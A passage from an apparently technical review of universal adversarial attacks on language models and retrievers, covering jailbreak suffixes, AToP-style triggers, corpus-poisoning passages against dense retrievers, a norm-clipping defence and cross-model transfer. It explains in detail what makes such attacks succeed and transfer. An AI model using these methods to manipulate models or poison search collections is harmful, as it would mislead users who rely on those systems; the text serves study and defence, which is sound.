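Suffixes didn't work best on related requests, as they would if they had overfitted to a prompt's subject. Those found for cybercrime requests succeeded on 48% of other cybercrime requests and 79% of requests about other illegal activities. This agrees with the weak effect of similarity that Ball and colleagues measured. The suffixes could still have overfitted to the exact wording of the source prompt, which is closer to what Wertheizer and colleagues propose. A researcher could test for this by tracking the loss on the source prompt and on a set of unseen prompts during the search, and checking whether the loss on the unseen prompts begins to rise while the loss on the source prompt is still falling.

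## How text extraction and cleaning affect the attack

The search is sensitive to the exact wording and layout of its texts, which depend partly on how the original documents were converted to plain text. Many optimisation corpora start as web pages. Software extracts the text, removes page elements such as menus and footers, and may split the rest into sentences. It then removes duplicates, cuts long texts to a maximum length and converts everything to tokens. Each step can change the averaged gradient, and so the tokens that the search chooses.

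### From web page to batch

The effects described here follow from the arithmetic of averaging and from the loss functions explained earlier. They are predictions, not measurements.

If poor extraction leaves some texts made up mostly of menus and button labels, the search averages over both these texts and prose, as in the earlier example with two corpora. A token that works well on menus can then score better than the best token for prose, even if most of the texts are prose.

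Menus would have an outsized effect on AToP, the attack that searches on Wikitext, because it hides only words in the first or last 10% of a text. If a 500-word page opens with a 50-word menu, every word hidden near the start comes from the menu.

Sentence splitting changes how much each document counts. If the attacker averages over whole articles, an article of five sentences has the same weight as one of 100. After splitting, the longer article has 20 times the weight. Splitting also changes which words AToP can hide. The last 10% of a 200-word passage is 20 words, but in a 20-word sentence it is only two. If the corpus separates punctuation from words, one of those two is the full stop, which the model can probably guess with near certainty. A text with the full stop hidden would therefore contribute little to the gradient at first.

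Duplicates also give a text more weight, so a cookie notice that appears 20 times among 512 texts counts 20 times as much as a text that appears once. The extra copies do not protect against overfitting, because they only repeat the same gradient.

Truncation usually keeps the start of a text. If a web page hasn't been cleaned, this can keep the menu and cut much of the article. With film reviews, it may remove praise that the trigger would have to outweigh, so a trigger found on shortened reviews could be too weak for full ones. If the software truncates the text after adding a suffix, it may cut off the suffix.

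Tokenisation determines which embeddings surround the trigger. RoBERTa, for example, has different tokens for a full stop attached to a word and one that follows a space, so spacing that a human reader would barely notice can change the gradient.

### How Wikitext differs from ordinary text

AToP and LinkPrompt searched on Wikitext, which is cleaner than most web text but has an unusual format. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, built the corpus from 28,595 Wikipedia articles rated "Good" or "Featured". They extracted the text through Wikipedia's API, removed sections that were mostly lists, deleted edit buttons left over from the HTML, and replaced formulas with a marker.

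They then ran the text through the Moses tokeniser, which separates punctuation from words, and adjusted it to split numbers as well. Finally, they replaced words that occurred fewer than three times with an unknown-word marker. The table shows examples of the results from the paper and from Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset*, the page that distributes the corpus.

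| Ordinary text | Wikitext |
|---|---|
| 8,600 | 8 @,@ 600 |
| one-dollar piece | one @-@ dollar piece |
| 2.9 in | 2 @.@ 9 in |
| James B. Longacre. | James B. Longacre . |
| Gold dollar (as a heading) | = Gold dollar = |
| A very rare word | Unknown-word marker |

Unknown-word markers replace 2.6% of the tokens in WikiText-2, which has 600 training articles, and 0.4% in WikiText-103, which has 28,475. If AToP hid one random word in each of 512 passages, about 13 of the hidden words would be markers with WikiText-2 and about two with WikiText-103. In the passages with a hidden marker, the attack would be optimised to stop the model from predicting a token that ordinary text doesn't contain. Xu and Wang used WikiText-2 for LinkPrompt, but Xu and colleagues don't specify which release they used for AToP.

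Both releases also come in a "raw" version, where "raw" means only that the text has no unknown-word markers. The raw version of WikiText-103 on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, still contains "one @-@ dollar", for example. Comparing the raw and non-raw versions would show the effect of the markers but not of cleaning in general, because edit buttons and lists have been removed from both.

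People don't write "@-@" inside compound words in reviews or tweets, so a search on Wikitext averages over contexts that a deployed classifier rarely receives. How much this matters probably depends on the model. BERT's tokeniser splits off punctuation with or without a space before it, so most of Wikitext's extra spaces make no difference to BERT, although the "@" signs do. The spaces also matter for RoBERTa. These formatting artefacts don't prevent transfer, since AToP's triggers worked on several kinds of text, but searching on normally formatted Wikipedia text might have produced stronger triggers.

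### Web fragments in AToP's triggers

AToP also provides the best-known evidence that badly cleaned text can affect an attack, but this evidence concerns the pre-training corpus. Of the 18 triggers that Xu and colleagues list, 14 contain an obvious piece of a web page, such as "Videos Loading Replay", "Details DMCA Share" or part of a message about disabling JavaScript. Two of the 14 contain part of the "edit" link found beside Wikipedia headings.

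Xu and colleagues conclude that such elements remained in the pre-training data and that the model learnt spurious correlations from them. They inferred this from reading the triggers and did not retrain a model on cleaner text to see whether the triggers changed.

The edit links give their explanation some support. Merity and colleagues had removed edit buttons from Wikitext, so the passages used in the search are an unlikely source of the links. The replacement rule scores every token in the vocabulary, including those absent from the passages, and RoBERTa's associations with edit links presumably come from pre-training.

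Still, the fragments don't show that dirty data caused the weakness. On a web page, "Share" and "Replay" usually appear beside other labels, not in the middle of a sentence. A model that has learnt this correctly will assign a lower probability to prose near these words, including the hidden word, and the search needs only that drop. A model trained on clean text might lack this association and have some other weakness that the search would find instead.

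The triggers "Organisers Crimes Against" and "The Last", which contain no web fragments, suggest what such a weakness could be. Both are unfinished phrases, and the search found them for prompts in which the trigger comes before the gap. They probably make the model predict a particular continuation, which it could have learnt to do from well-edited books.

Xu and colleagues also found that RoBERTa's triggers worked on classifiers built from BERT, which Google pre-trained on Wikipedia and books. If the triggers worked only because of leftover web-page elements, they should have had little effect on these classifiers. However, the BERT experiment has no random-word baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the trigger search.

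### Restricting the trigger vocabulary

Attackers also filter the tokens they build a trigger from. This doesn't change the gradient at a given step, but it removes some of the candidates that would rank highly by gradient.

In the film-review attack, Wallace and colleagues used a list of sentiment words to stop the search from choosing words that express an opinion. Without this ban, the search could make a mildly negative review look positive by putting "amazing" in front of it three times. A classifier that labelled the result positive would hardly be making a mistake, because the text would now contain a good deal of praise. Success rates without the ban would therefore mix genuine errors with reasonable responses to a changed text.

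The ban on obvious sentiment words matters even more when comparing corpora. "Terrible" is negative in reviews of films, restaurants and baby products, so a trigger made of words like it would work in all these domains, and an attacker could choose it without a search. Two optimisation corpora might then seem equally good only because both led to the same obvious words.

A fixed list can't catch everything, as the word "useless" in Singla and colleagues' triggers showed. It also misses words whose connotations depend on the domain. The trigger that Wallace and colleagues found for negative film reviews contains "comedy" twice. "Comedy" is not a sentiment word, but it may be a good sign in a film review. It would probably help the attack less on magazine reviews.

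Other filters restrict the trigger to text that a person could type. When Wallace and colleagues attacked a sentiment model that reads words character by character, they allowed only letters, digits and common punctuation so that the search could not insert the model's internal markers for the beginning and end of a word.

A vocabulary filter could also test how much web fragments matter in AToP. A researcher could ban button labels, HTML tags and edit links, then repeat the search on the same RoBERTa model. If the success rate fell close to that of random words, the attack would depend on the fragments. If it barely fell, they would be just one of several weaknesses that the search can exploit. This test would not show where the weakness came from, but it would take far less compute than pre-training a new model.

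### Tokens that change when written out

A search produces a sequence of tokens, but an attacker usually has to submit text, which the model's software splits into tokens again. The new tokens may differ from the optimised ones. Guo and colleagues give an example from GBDA, their method for editing single inputs. The search chose the tokens "jui" and "cy", which together spell "juicy", but the tokeniser split that word into "juic" and "y", so the model received different embeddings.

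Guo and colleagues report a token error rate of roughly 2%, or an average of one changed token in a 50-token text. GBDA keeps most of the original tokens, and the conversion normally leaves these unchanged, so the errors are probably concentrated in and around the edits. If GBDA edited five of the 50 tokens and all the errors fell on those five, an average of one in five edited tokens would change.

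Guo and colleagues nevertheless found that the converted texts still fooled the model and that the errors had little effect on accuracy. They suggest drawing new samples until the conversion leaves one unchanged. When Wallace and colleagues attacked GPT-2, they converted the trigger to text and back after each replacement in the search. They found that changes in tokenisation rarely affected the search because the triggers were so short.

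Checking the trigger alone may not be enough, because its last token can merge with the first characters of the text that follows. The format of the optimisation corpus could therefore matter. If a space always followed the trigger during the search, the trigger may be tokenised differently when someone pastes it directly before a word or a quotation mark.

### Near-duplicates in test sets

Duplicates that appear in both the optimisation and test sets can make an attack seem more general than it is. A trigger might succeed on a test text only because it was optimised on a close paraphrase of that text. Studies of retrieval attacks have the same problem when training and test queries overlap.

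AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests for testing chat models, has many near-duplicates. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that 24 of the benchmark's 520 requests contain the word "bomb".

 

Most of these requests ask for nearly the same thing in different words. The list in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* also includes a few about using a bomb rather than making one. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) reports the same number and warns that a model may refuse all such requests or answer all of them, which would bias the results.

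The repetition probably comes from how the dataset was made. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), its creators wrote 50 requests by hand, showed a language model five at a time, and asked for ten new ones each round. About 500 requests would take some 50 rounds, so the model would have seen each handwritten example about five times.

This one group of near-duplicates can inflate a success rate only slightly. If an attacker optimises a suffix on 25 randomly chosen requests, there is about a 70% chance that they include at least one of the 24. The others would then make up less than 5% of the test requests, so they could add at most five percentage points. The loss of precision is more serious. If all 24 succeed or fail together, a rate measured on all 520 requests is only as precise as one measured on

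$$\frac{520^2}{496+24^2}\approx 252$$

independent requests. Other groups of similar requests would lower this number further.

Removing near-duplicates has a drawback too, because it can leave so few requests per topic that the results for each topic are noisy. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) criticises a pruned version of AdvBench for this, since it has almost a single request per topic. Researchers can instead keep the paraphrases but put all requests on a topic on the same side of the split, so that the test measures transfer to new topics. Averaging within each topic before averaging across topics then stops the largest groups from dominating the result.

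Testing on a different dataset helps but doesn't guarantee independence. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) compares 250 AdvBench requests with HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. It finds no duplicates, even after normalising the text, but it finds related intents, so it does not claim that the two datasets are fully independent.

### An experiment to isolate cleaning

To measure the effect of cleaning, a researcher could prepare two optimisation corpora from the same web pages: a raw one with all the visible text, and a cleaned one with only the main text and no duplicates. Both would contain the same number of texts and tokens. Cleaning shortens a page, so the researcher should make up the difference with more text from the same pages, because adding new pages would also change the subject matter.

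The model, loss, trigger length and number of search steps would stay the same. Each random seed would fix the starting trigger and the order of the pages for one search on each corpus, so the results come in pairs. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a ten-point difference without pairing takes about 35 searches on each corpus. If the paired results had a correlation of 0.5, about 18 pairs would be enough. The correlation might be lower, though, because two searches diverge once they choose different tokens.

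For an attack like AToP, the researcher should run the experiment both with words hidden only in the main text and with words hidden anywhere on the page. If the raw corpus changes the results only in the second case, the cause is the words the model has to predict. If it changes the results in both cases, the surrounding clutter also matters. Testing intermediate versions of the corpus, each adding one cleaning step, would show which step has the most effect.

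The tests should cover several domains, such as news, tweets, product reviews and uncleaned web pages, with a random-word baseline for each and no near-duplicates of the optimisation texts. Testing on a single domain could be misleading, because triggers found on uncleaned pages might work better on messy text than on edited prose.

To test Xu and colleagues' explanation, a researcher would instead need to vary the pre-training corpus. They could pre-train two small models from the same initial weights, one on raw pages and one on cleaned pages, using the same tokeniser so that both searches have the same candidate tokens. Running the same Wikitext search on both would show whether web fragments disappear from the triggers for the model trained on cleaned pages. If they disappeared but the success rate stayed the same, dirty data would explain the wording of AToP's triggers but not the models'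 vulnerability to them.

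## Transfer between domains in document retrieval

Experiments on search systems give the most direct evidence about transfer between domains, because the attacker can change the text without changing the model. Zhong and colleagues optimised passages on queries from one dataset and inserted them into the retrieval collections of others, using the same retriever throughout. In the transfer tests by Song and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, the model changed along with the text.

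### One passage for many queries

A dense retriever has one encoder for queries, $E_q$, and one for passages, $E_p$. It scores a passage by the dot product of the two vectors. The attacker has a set $Q$ of training queries and looks for the passage

$$a=\underset{a'}{\arg\max}\;\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_q(q)^{\top}E_p(a')$$

Zhong and colleagues start from a random 50-token passage and run a HotFlip search for 5,000 steps, using a batch of 64 queries and testing 100 candidate tokens at each step.

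Because the dot product is linear, the objective equals $\bar q^{\top}E_p(a')$, where $\bar q$ is the average query vector. The optimisation corpus therefore affects the objective only through this average, so different sets of queries with the same average give the same objective. This isn't true of the attacks on classifiers, whose losses are not linear. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* uses the linearity to average each batch of query vectors in advance, which cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes.

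One average can't represent questions about basketball and plant biology equally well. To make 50 passages, Zhong and colleagues therefore sort the query vectors into 50 groups with k-means, an algorithm that places each vector in the group with the nearest average. This reduces the 132,803 training questions in Natural Questions to 50 average vectors. They then optimise one passage per group. The passages are gibberish but reflect their groups. For example, the one for basketball questions contains "bulls" and "russell".

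### Results across nine datasets

The table shows how often at least one of 50 passages appeared in Contriever's top 20 results. Figures in italics are for held-out queries from the dataset used in the search.

| Target dataset | Task | Passages in collection | Optimised on Natural Questions | Optimised on MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Questions about Wikipedia | 2.7 million | *99.4%* | 98.7% |
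| MS MARCO | Web search | 8.8 million | 95.3% | *98.6%* |
| HotpotQA | Questions about Wikipedia | 5.2 million | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| FiQA | Financial questions | 58,000 | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Quora | Finding similar questions | 522,000 | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| FEVER | Checking claims against Wikipedia | 5.4 million | 97.9% | 86.4% |
| TREC-COVID | Biomedical search | 171,000 | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| ArguAna | Finding counterarguments | 8,700 | 69.6% | 69.8% |
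| SCIDOCS | Predicting citations | 26,000 | 76.1% | 71.4% |

On the seven datasets that neither search used, passages from Natural Questions and MS MARCO perform almost equally well, averaging 89.3% and 89.0% respectively.

The largest differences are on FEVER and TREC-COVID. TREC-COVID has only 50 queries, so its ten-point gap comes from five of them. If each source were equally likely to win each of those five, the same source would win all five about 6% of the time. FEVER has 6,666 test queries, so the choice of queries can't explain its 11.5-point gap, although another run of the search might give a different gap. Natural Questions and FEVER both draw on Wikipedia, which may explain why Natural Questions is the better source. HotpotQA also draws on Wikipedia, but both sources reach 100% on it, so it can't show a difference.

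Attack success is lowest on the two smallest collections, ArguAna and SCIDOCS, even though an attack passage has fewer real passages to outrank there. The type of query is a more likely reason than collection size. Queries in ArguAna are whole arguments averaging 193 words, while questions in Natural Questions average nine. In SCIDOCS, the system has to find the papers that a given paper cites. The attack does better on datasets whose queries are more like the questions and searches used to optimise it.

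### Whether overlapping queries explain the transfer

The attack might work on other datasets simply because they contain similar queries. Natural Questions covers so many subjects that a question about finance could easily have a close match among its training questions. If so, the passage that works best on that match should also work on the finance question.

Zhong and colleagues tested this with the 50 passages from Natural Questions. For each test query, they found the most similar training question and inserted only the passage that scored highest on that question. In a second version, they inserted the passage made for the k-means group nearest to the test query. The last column of the table is the result with all 50 passages minus the nearest-question result.

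| Target dataset | All 50 passages | Passage for nearest question | Passage for nearest group | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 99.4% | 93.9% | 94.2% | 5.5 |
| HotpotQA | 100.0% | 97.3% | 97.9% | 2.7 |
| Quora | 97.2% | 81.0% | 80.2% | 16.2 |
| MS MARCO | 95.3% | 77.1% | 76.3% | 18.2 |
| FiQA | 94.1% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 19.6 |
| TREC-COVID | 90.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 22.0 |
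| FEVER | 97.9% | 63.9% | 82.3% | 34.0 |
| ArguAna | 69.6% | 23.5% | 22.2% | 46.1 |
| SCIDOCS | 76.1% | 25.2% | 28.6% | 50.9 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that overlap doesn't fully explain the transfer. The test also cuts the attack from 50 passages to one, which would lower success even if overlap fully explained the transfer. On held-out questions from Natural Questions, however, the same cut lowers success by only 5.5 points.

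Adding more attack passages can't turn a success into a failure, because only another attack passage could push the matched one out of the top 20. The difference column therefore shows the share of queries that returned an attack passage only because the attacker had inserted passages matched to other questions. On SCIDOCS, this was 50.9% of queries, or two thirds of all successes.

The test doesn't show whether matching helps outside the source dataset, because it has no comparison with a passage picked at random from the 50. A result from *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* suggests that it may help very little. One passage optimised with HotFlip on Natural Questions, without grouping or matching, succeeded on 27.0% of SCIDOCS queries and 69.7% of FiQA queries, compared with 25.2% and 74.5% for the matched passages. The set-ups differ, however. The unmatched passage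 had only 30 tokens, which should make it weaker, but it competed against a sample of 10,000 real passages, which makes success easier.

### The role of vector length

For a given query, the dot product ranks passages by

$$\|E_p(p)\|\cos\theta$$

where $\|E_p(p)\|$ is the length, or norm, of the passage's vector and $\theta$ is its angle to the query's vector. An attacker can raise the score by pointing the passage's vector more towards the query or by making it longer. No vector can point towards thousands of different queries at once, but a longer one scores higher on every query with which it has a positive cosine.

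Attack passages for Contriever have very long vectors. In one experiment on ArguAna, *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* reports a norm of 8.51 for attack passages and 1.69 for ordinary ones. A good answer with a cosine of 0.8 to the query (an angle of 37 degrees) would score 0.8 × 1.69, or about 1.35, leaving out the query's norm, which is the same for every passage. The attack passage would beat it with any cosine above 1.35/8.51, or 0.16, which allows an angle of up to 81 degrees.

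Zhong and colleagues tested a defence that limits the norm of every passage in the collection to a constant $\alpha$:

$$E_{\text{clip}}(p)=E_p(p)\,\frac{\min(\|E_p(p)\|,\alpha)}{\|E_p(p)\|}$$

They applied it to Contriever on Natural Questions, with 50 attack passages. Retrieval accuracy is the top-20 accuracy without an attack.

| Maximum norm | Attack success | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
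| No limit | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| All norms equal | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Clipping embedding norms at 1.75 removes almost all of the attack's success and lowers accuracy by 3.3 points. The attack evidently depended on passages with large norms. Zhong and colleagues did not optimise new passages against the clipped scores, so the experiment doesn't show that clipping makes Contriever safe.

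Length also helps explain why the source corpus matters so little for Contriever. A passage that ranks highly mainly because its vector is long doesn't need to be close to any particular query, so it doesn't need to be optimised on similar ones. But length alone isn't enough, because two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and a perpendicular vector scores zero however long it is. Queries from different datasets must therefore share something in Contriever's vector space, perhaps a direction that separates questions from other text. The averages of Natural Questions and MS MARCO would both contain this component, so a search on either would find it. Arguments and scientific papers might contain less of it, which would fit the lower success on ArguAna and SCIDOCS. Measuring the angles between the datasets' average query vectors would test this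 with little computation.

By contrast, BM25, a traditional search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query, has no vectors to lengthen. When Zhong and colleagues optimised passages against it directly, they got passages of one repeated word, such as "what" 50 times, and none of the attacks succeeded.

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* also tests an attacker who has no queries and optimises passages to resemble the average of the passages in the target collection. Against Contriever, the attack succeeded on over 80% of queries in both ArguAna and FiQA when the inserted passages equalled 0.01% of the collection, or about one passage for ArguAna and six for FiQA.

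On ArguAna, roughly one passage optimised on the collection's own text did better than 50 optimised on Natural Questions, which reached 69.6%. ArguAna's passages are arguments about as long as its queries, so they substitute well for the queries. The source corpus can evidently matter even for Contriever when the target's queries are unlike ordinary questions.

### Retrievers that are harder to attack

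The cross-domain table covers only Contriever, which was trained on unlabelled text and is unusually easy to attack. Zhong and colleagues also attacked retrievers trained on pairs of questions and relevant passages, but tested those attacks only on queries from the dataset used to create them. With 50 adversarial passages, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions was 18.8% and 28.3% for two versions of the retriever DPR and 34.3% for the retriever ANCE. On MS MARCO, the success rates for all three were between 11.6% and 16.3%. With 500 passages, the attack succeeded on at least half of the Natural Questions test queries for every retriever tested.

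The 2025 reproduction confirmed most of these results but not those for Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions.

| Retriever | Passages | Zhong and colleagues | Reproduction with their code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 1 | 84.2% | 80.1% |
| Contriever | 50 | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Fine-tuned Contriever | 1 | 0.5% | 48.4% |
| Fine-tuned Contriever | 50 | 80.9% | 96.0% |
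| DPR trained on Natural Questions | 50 | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| ANCE | 50 | 34.3% | 34.5% |

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* suggests that the original 0.5% may be a typo. A typo in one figure can't explain the whole discrepancy, because the reproduced figures for this retriever are higher in all six comparisons. On MS MARCO with 50 passages, the reproduced success rate was 95.3%, compared with 34.9% in the original paper. If the reproduction is right, training on labelled pairs did little to protect Contriever, and the resistance of DPR and ANCE has some other cause. The reproduction did not include the cross-domain table.

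*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* tests supervised retrievers across domains. It uses one 30-token passage, optimised on either Natural Questions (NQ) or MS MARCO (MS). The table gives average success over four runs, and the dash presumably means zero.

| Target dataset | Contriever, from NQ | Contriever, from MS | ANCE, from NQ | ANCE, from MS | Multi-dataset DPR, from NQ | Multi-dataset DPR, from MS |
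|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA | 64.9% | 86.5% | 6.3% | 18.0% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 46.8% | 52.6% | 37.7% | 69.8% | 8.5% | 26.2% |
| Quora | 73.9% | 86.9% | 77.7% | 91.1% | 4.9% | 22.3% |
| SCIDOCS | 21.1% | 23.2% | 9.8% | 31.9% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 22.9% | 29.1% | 6.8% | 30.3% | – | 2.4% |

These success rates are much higher than they would be on full collections, because the study cut large collections to a random 10,000 passages, or about one passage in 268 for Natural Questions. An attack passage that just reached the top 20 in that sample would probably rank below more than 5,000 real passages in the full collection. This helps explain why a single HotFlip passage against ANCE scored 65.7% on Natural Questions in this study but 1.0% in the work of Zhong and colleagues.

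The comparison between sources is still informative, since both were tested on the same collections. MS MARCO was the better source in 24 of the 25 combinations of five retrievers and five targets. For ANCE, average success was 48% with MS MARCO and 28% with the other source. Even for Contriever, the averages were 56% and 46%. The near-tie in the table by Zhong and colleagues may therefore be partly a ceiling effect, since with 50 passages and such a vulnerable retriever, both sources came close to 100% on many targets.

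The study suggests that MS MARCO works better because it has more training queries, about 533,000 compared with 133,000. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the search for a single passage depends on the average query vector, and 133,000 queries are already enough to estimate it very precisely. Where the average lies probably matters more. MS MARCO consists of web searches on all kinds of subjects, so its average may be closer to those of the other datasets.

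The target also makes a large difference. The attack on the DPR version trained on several datasets was more effective in a different domain. This retriever returned the MS MARCO passage for 22.3% of Quora queries but only 12.8% of held-out MS MARCO queries.

### Stronger attacks and newer embedding models

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) developed a stronger search and tested it on nine retrievers, several of which rank by cosine similarity and so ignore vector length. Each attack passage begins with a fixed statement that the attacker wants people to see, followed by 100 optimised tokens. The search changes several tokens per step and checks that each candidate's tokens stay the same when converted to text and back. Ben-Tov and Sharif count a success only if an attack passage reaches the top 10.

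With 100 passages optimised on 25,000 varied MS MARCO queries, the attack succeeded on only 5% to 20% of held-out queries for most retrievers. The same passages did better on FiQA and SciFact than on MS MARCO. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that varied source queries help an attack transfer to datasets with a narrower range of subjects. Collection size could also explain the difference. A hundred passages are 0.17% of FiQA's collection but only 0.001% of MS MARCO's, and a query in a small collection has fewer good answers for them to outrank. Cutting the MS MARCO collection to the size of FiQA's would separate the two explanations.

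Attacks on a single subject were far more effective. Ben-Tov and Sharif took half of the MS MARCO queries about a concept such as Harry Potter and optimised ten passages on them. For six of the nine retrievers, an attack passage reached the top 10 for more than half of the remaining queries, averaged over eight concepts. Covering one subject is easier than covering all of them, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the optimisation corpus. But it suggests that, against most retrievers, an attacker gains more from a few queries on the right subject than from thousands of general ones.

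A later test gave similar results. *TROPT* (2026), which describes software for this kind of optimisation, reports success rates of 72% and 76% on two embedding models with ten passages optimised on 61 targeted queries. The researchers used Ben-Tov and Sharif's search on models with available gradients and a random search on the others. They tested the passages on 62 other queries from the same set, so the result does not measure transfer to another domain.

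*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on newer retrievers built on large language models. Li and colleagues ran the faster version of the attack by Zhong and colleagues on Contriever and seven newer retrievers, all of which except BGE-M3 are built on large language models. The training queries came from the same dataset as the test queries. The table shows top-20 success with 50 passages, averaged over five runs.

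| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newer models are much harder to attack with general queries, even when those queries come from the right dataset. Part of the difference may come from the attack. Using their stronger search, Ben-Tov and Sharif found the smallest Qwen3 embedding model about as vulnerable to single-subject attacks as the average of their nine main retrievers. Model size may also contribute, since Li and colleagues found that attack success on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 11.0% for the largest.

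Li and colleagues also looked for properties that predict which retrievers are vulnerable. They left out Contriever because its long attack vectors would distort the comparison. On MS MARCO, attacks succeeded more often on retrievers whose passage vectors point in similar directions, with a correlation of 0.91. This would fit the idea that a passage can be retrieved for many queries when their vectors share a direction. But the correlation comes from seven retrievers, four of which had success rates below 1%. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model to spread its vectors out, but they tested it on reworded queries and not on attack passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether spreading the vectors would stop the attack.

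A useful cross-domain test would need a retriever on which the attack succeeds only some of the time. Contriever is too easy to attack and GTE too hard, so two source corpora could give similar results on either one even if they differ. BGE-M3 and Linq would be better, at least with HotpotQA as the target, because the attack succeeds on about half of HotpotQA's queries when the attacker has the right training data. A researcher could optimise 50 passages on each of several source corpora and measure how much of that success remains.

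## Transfer between models

An attacker who can't see a system's weights can search for a trigger on another model and hope that it carries over.

A trigger may have a low success rate on the second model because it depends on details of the model used to find it, or because the second model resists triggers in general, including those found with its own gradients. A researcher has to compare the transferred attack with a direct attack on the second model to tell these causes apart.

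### Classifiers and question answering

Wallace and colleagues used the gradients of ESIM and Decomposable Attention to find one-word SNLI triggers, then tested them on a version of Decomposable Attention that uses ELMo embeddings. ELMo computes a word's vector from its context, while the GloVe embeddings in the other two models give each word one fixed vector. The ELMo model has the same training data as the other two and the same architecture as one of them.

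The triggers reduced accuracy slightly more on the ELMo model than on the original Decomposable Attention model for all three labels. The five best words for each label cut the ELMo model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.6% on entailment pairs, from 83.0% to 19.0% on neutral pairs and from 85.2% to 65.8% on contradiction pairs. However, SNLI is an easy case, since almost any unrelated word breaks entailment.

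The SQuAD results vary more. All the models in the table were trained on SQuAD but differ in embeddings, tokenisation or architecture. The figures show how often each model returned exactly the false answer.

| Trigger | BiDAF | QANet | ELMo-based model | Character-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Why" | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| "Who", found on BiDAF | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
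| "Who", found on an ensemble | 34.4% | 28.9% | 7.3% | 33.5% |

The ELMo-based model is the most vulnerable of the four to the "why" trigger and the least vulnerable to both "who" triggers. The samples of 155 "why" questions and 1,109 "who" questions are too large for chance to explain this. Whether an attack transfers therefore depends on the trigger as well as the two models.

Searching on an ensemble of models made the "who" trigger less effective on BiDAF but raised its average success on the other three models from 13.8% to 23.2%. Averaging over models may work like averaging over texts, by making the search less likely to choose tokens that suit only one model or text. For "why" questions, the ensemble search found the same trigger as the search on BiDAF.

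Part of this transfer may come from the false answer itself, which on its own fooled BiDAF on 13.8% of "who" questions. If the other models pick it equally often, the 15.4% success rate on the character-based model is little evidence that the optimised words transferred.

Song and colleagues transferred their natural triggers from recurrent classifiers to classifiers built on BERT, which has a different architecture, tokeniser and pre-training. The triggers lowered accuracy by 14 to 51 points. A 51-point drop is a strong attack, but a 14-point drop is unimpressive, because the best of 256 random word sequences had cut the original film-review classifier's accuracy on positive reviews by 40 points.

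AToP's triggers transferred from RoBERTa to BERT. The two models have nearly the same architecture, and RoBERTa's pre-training corpus includes the kinds of text that BERT was trained on, but their tokenisers differ. Xu and Wang report that LinkPrompt's triggers also transferred to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are much larger and use other tokenisers.

For text generation, Wallace and colleagues report that a trigger found on the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, also worked on the 345-million-parameter version. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* reports that the same trigger also worked on Meta's OPT-350M, which shares GPT-2's tokeniser and general design but not its training data. The OPT result is based on observing generated text, and the paper gives no success rate for it.

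### Attacks that edit one text at a time

Attacks that rewrite individual texts give another measure of transfer, although they don't produce universal triggers. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) attacks classifiers by replacing up to a quarter of a text's tokens with substitutes proposed by a language model. It assigns a probability to changing each token and to each possible substitute. At each step it samples 20 sets of edits, averages the gradients of the loss on them and uses the average to adjust the probabilities. After the last step, it samples the actual edits from these probabilities.

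Hou and colleagues tested the edited texts on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all fine-tuned on the same film reviews (SST-2). The three models have similar architectures but different tokenisers. The table also includes BAE-R, an attack that queries the source model without using its gradients.

| Edits found on | Edits tried on | TextGrad | BAE-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | The same model (average) | 94.5% | 86.1% |
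| BERT | RoBERTa | 64.9% | 55.9% |
| BERT | ALBERT | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| RoBERTa | BERT | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| RoBERTa | ALBERT | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| ALBERT | BERT | 49.7% | 53.4% |
| ALBERT | RoBERTa | 58.1% | 58.2% |

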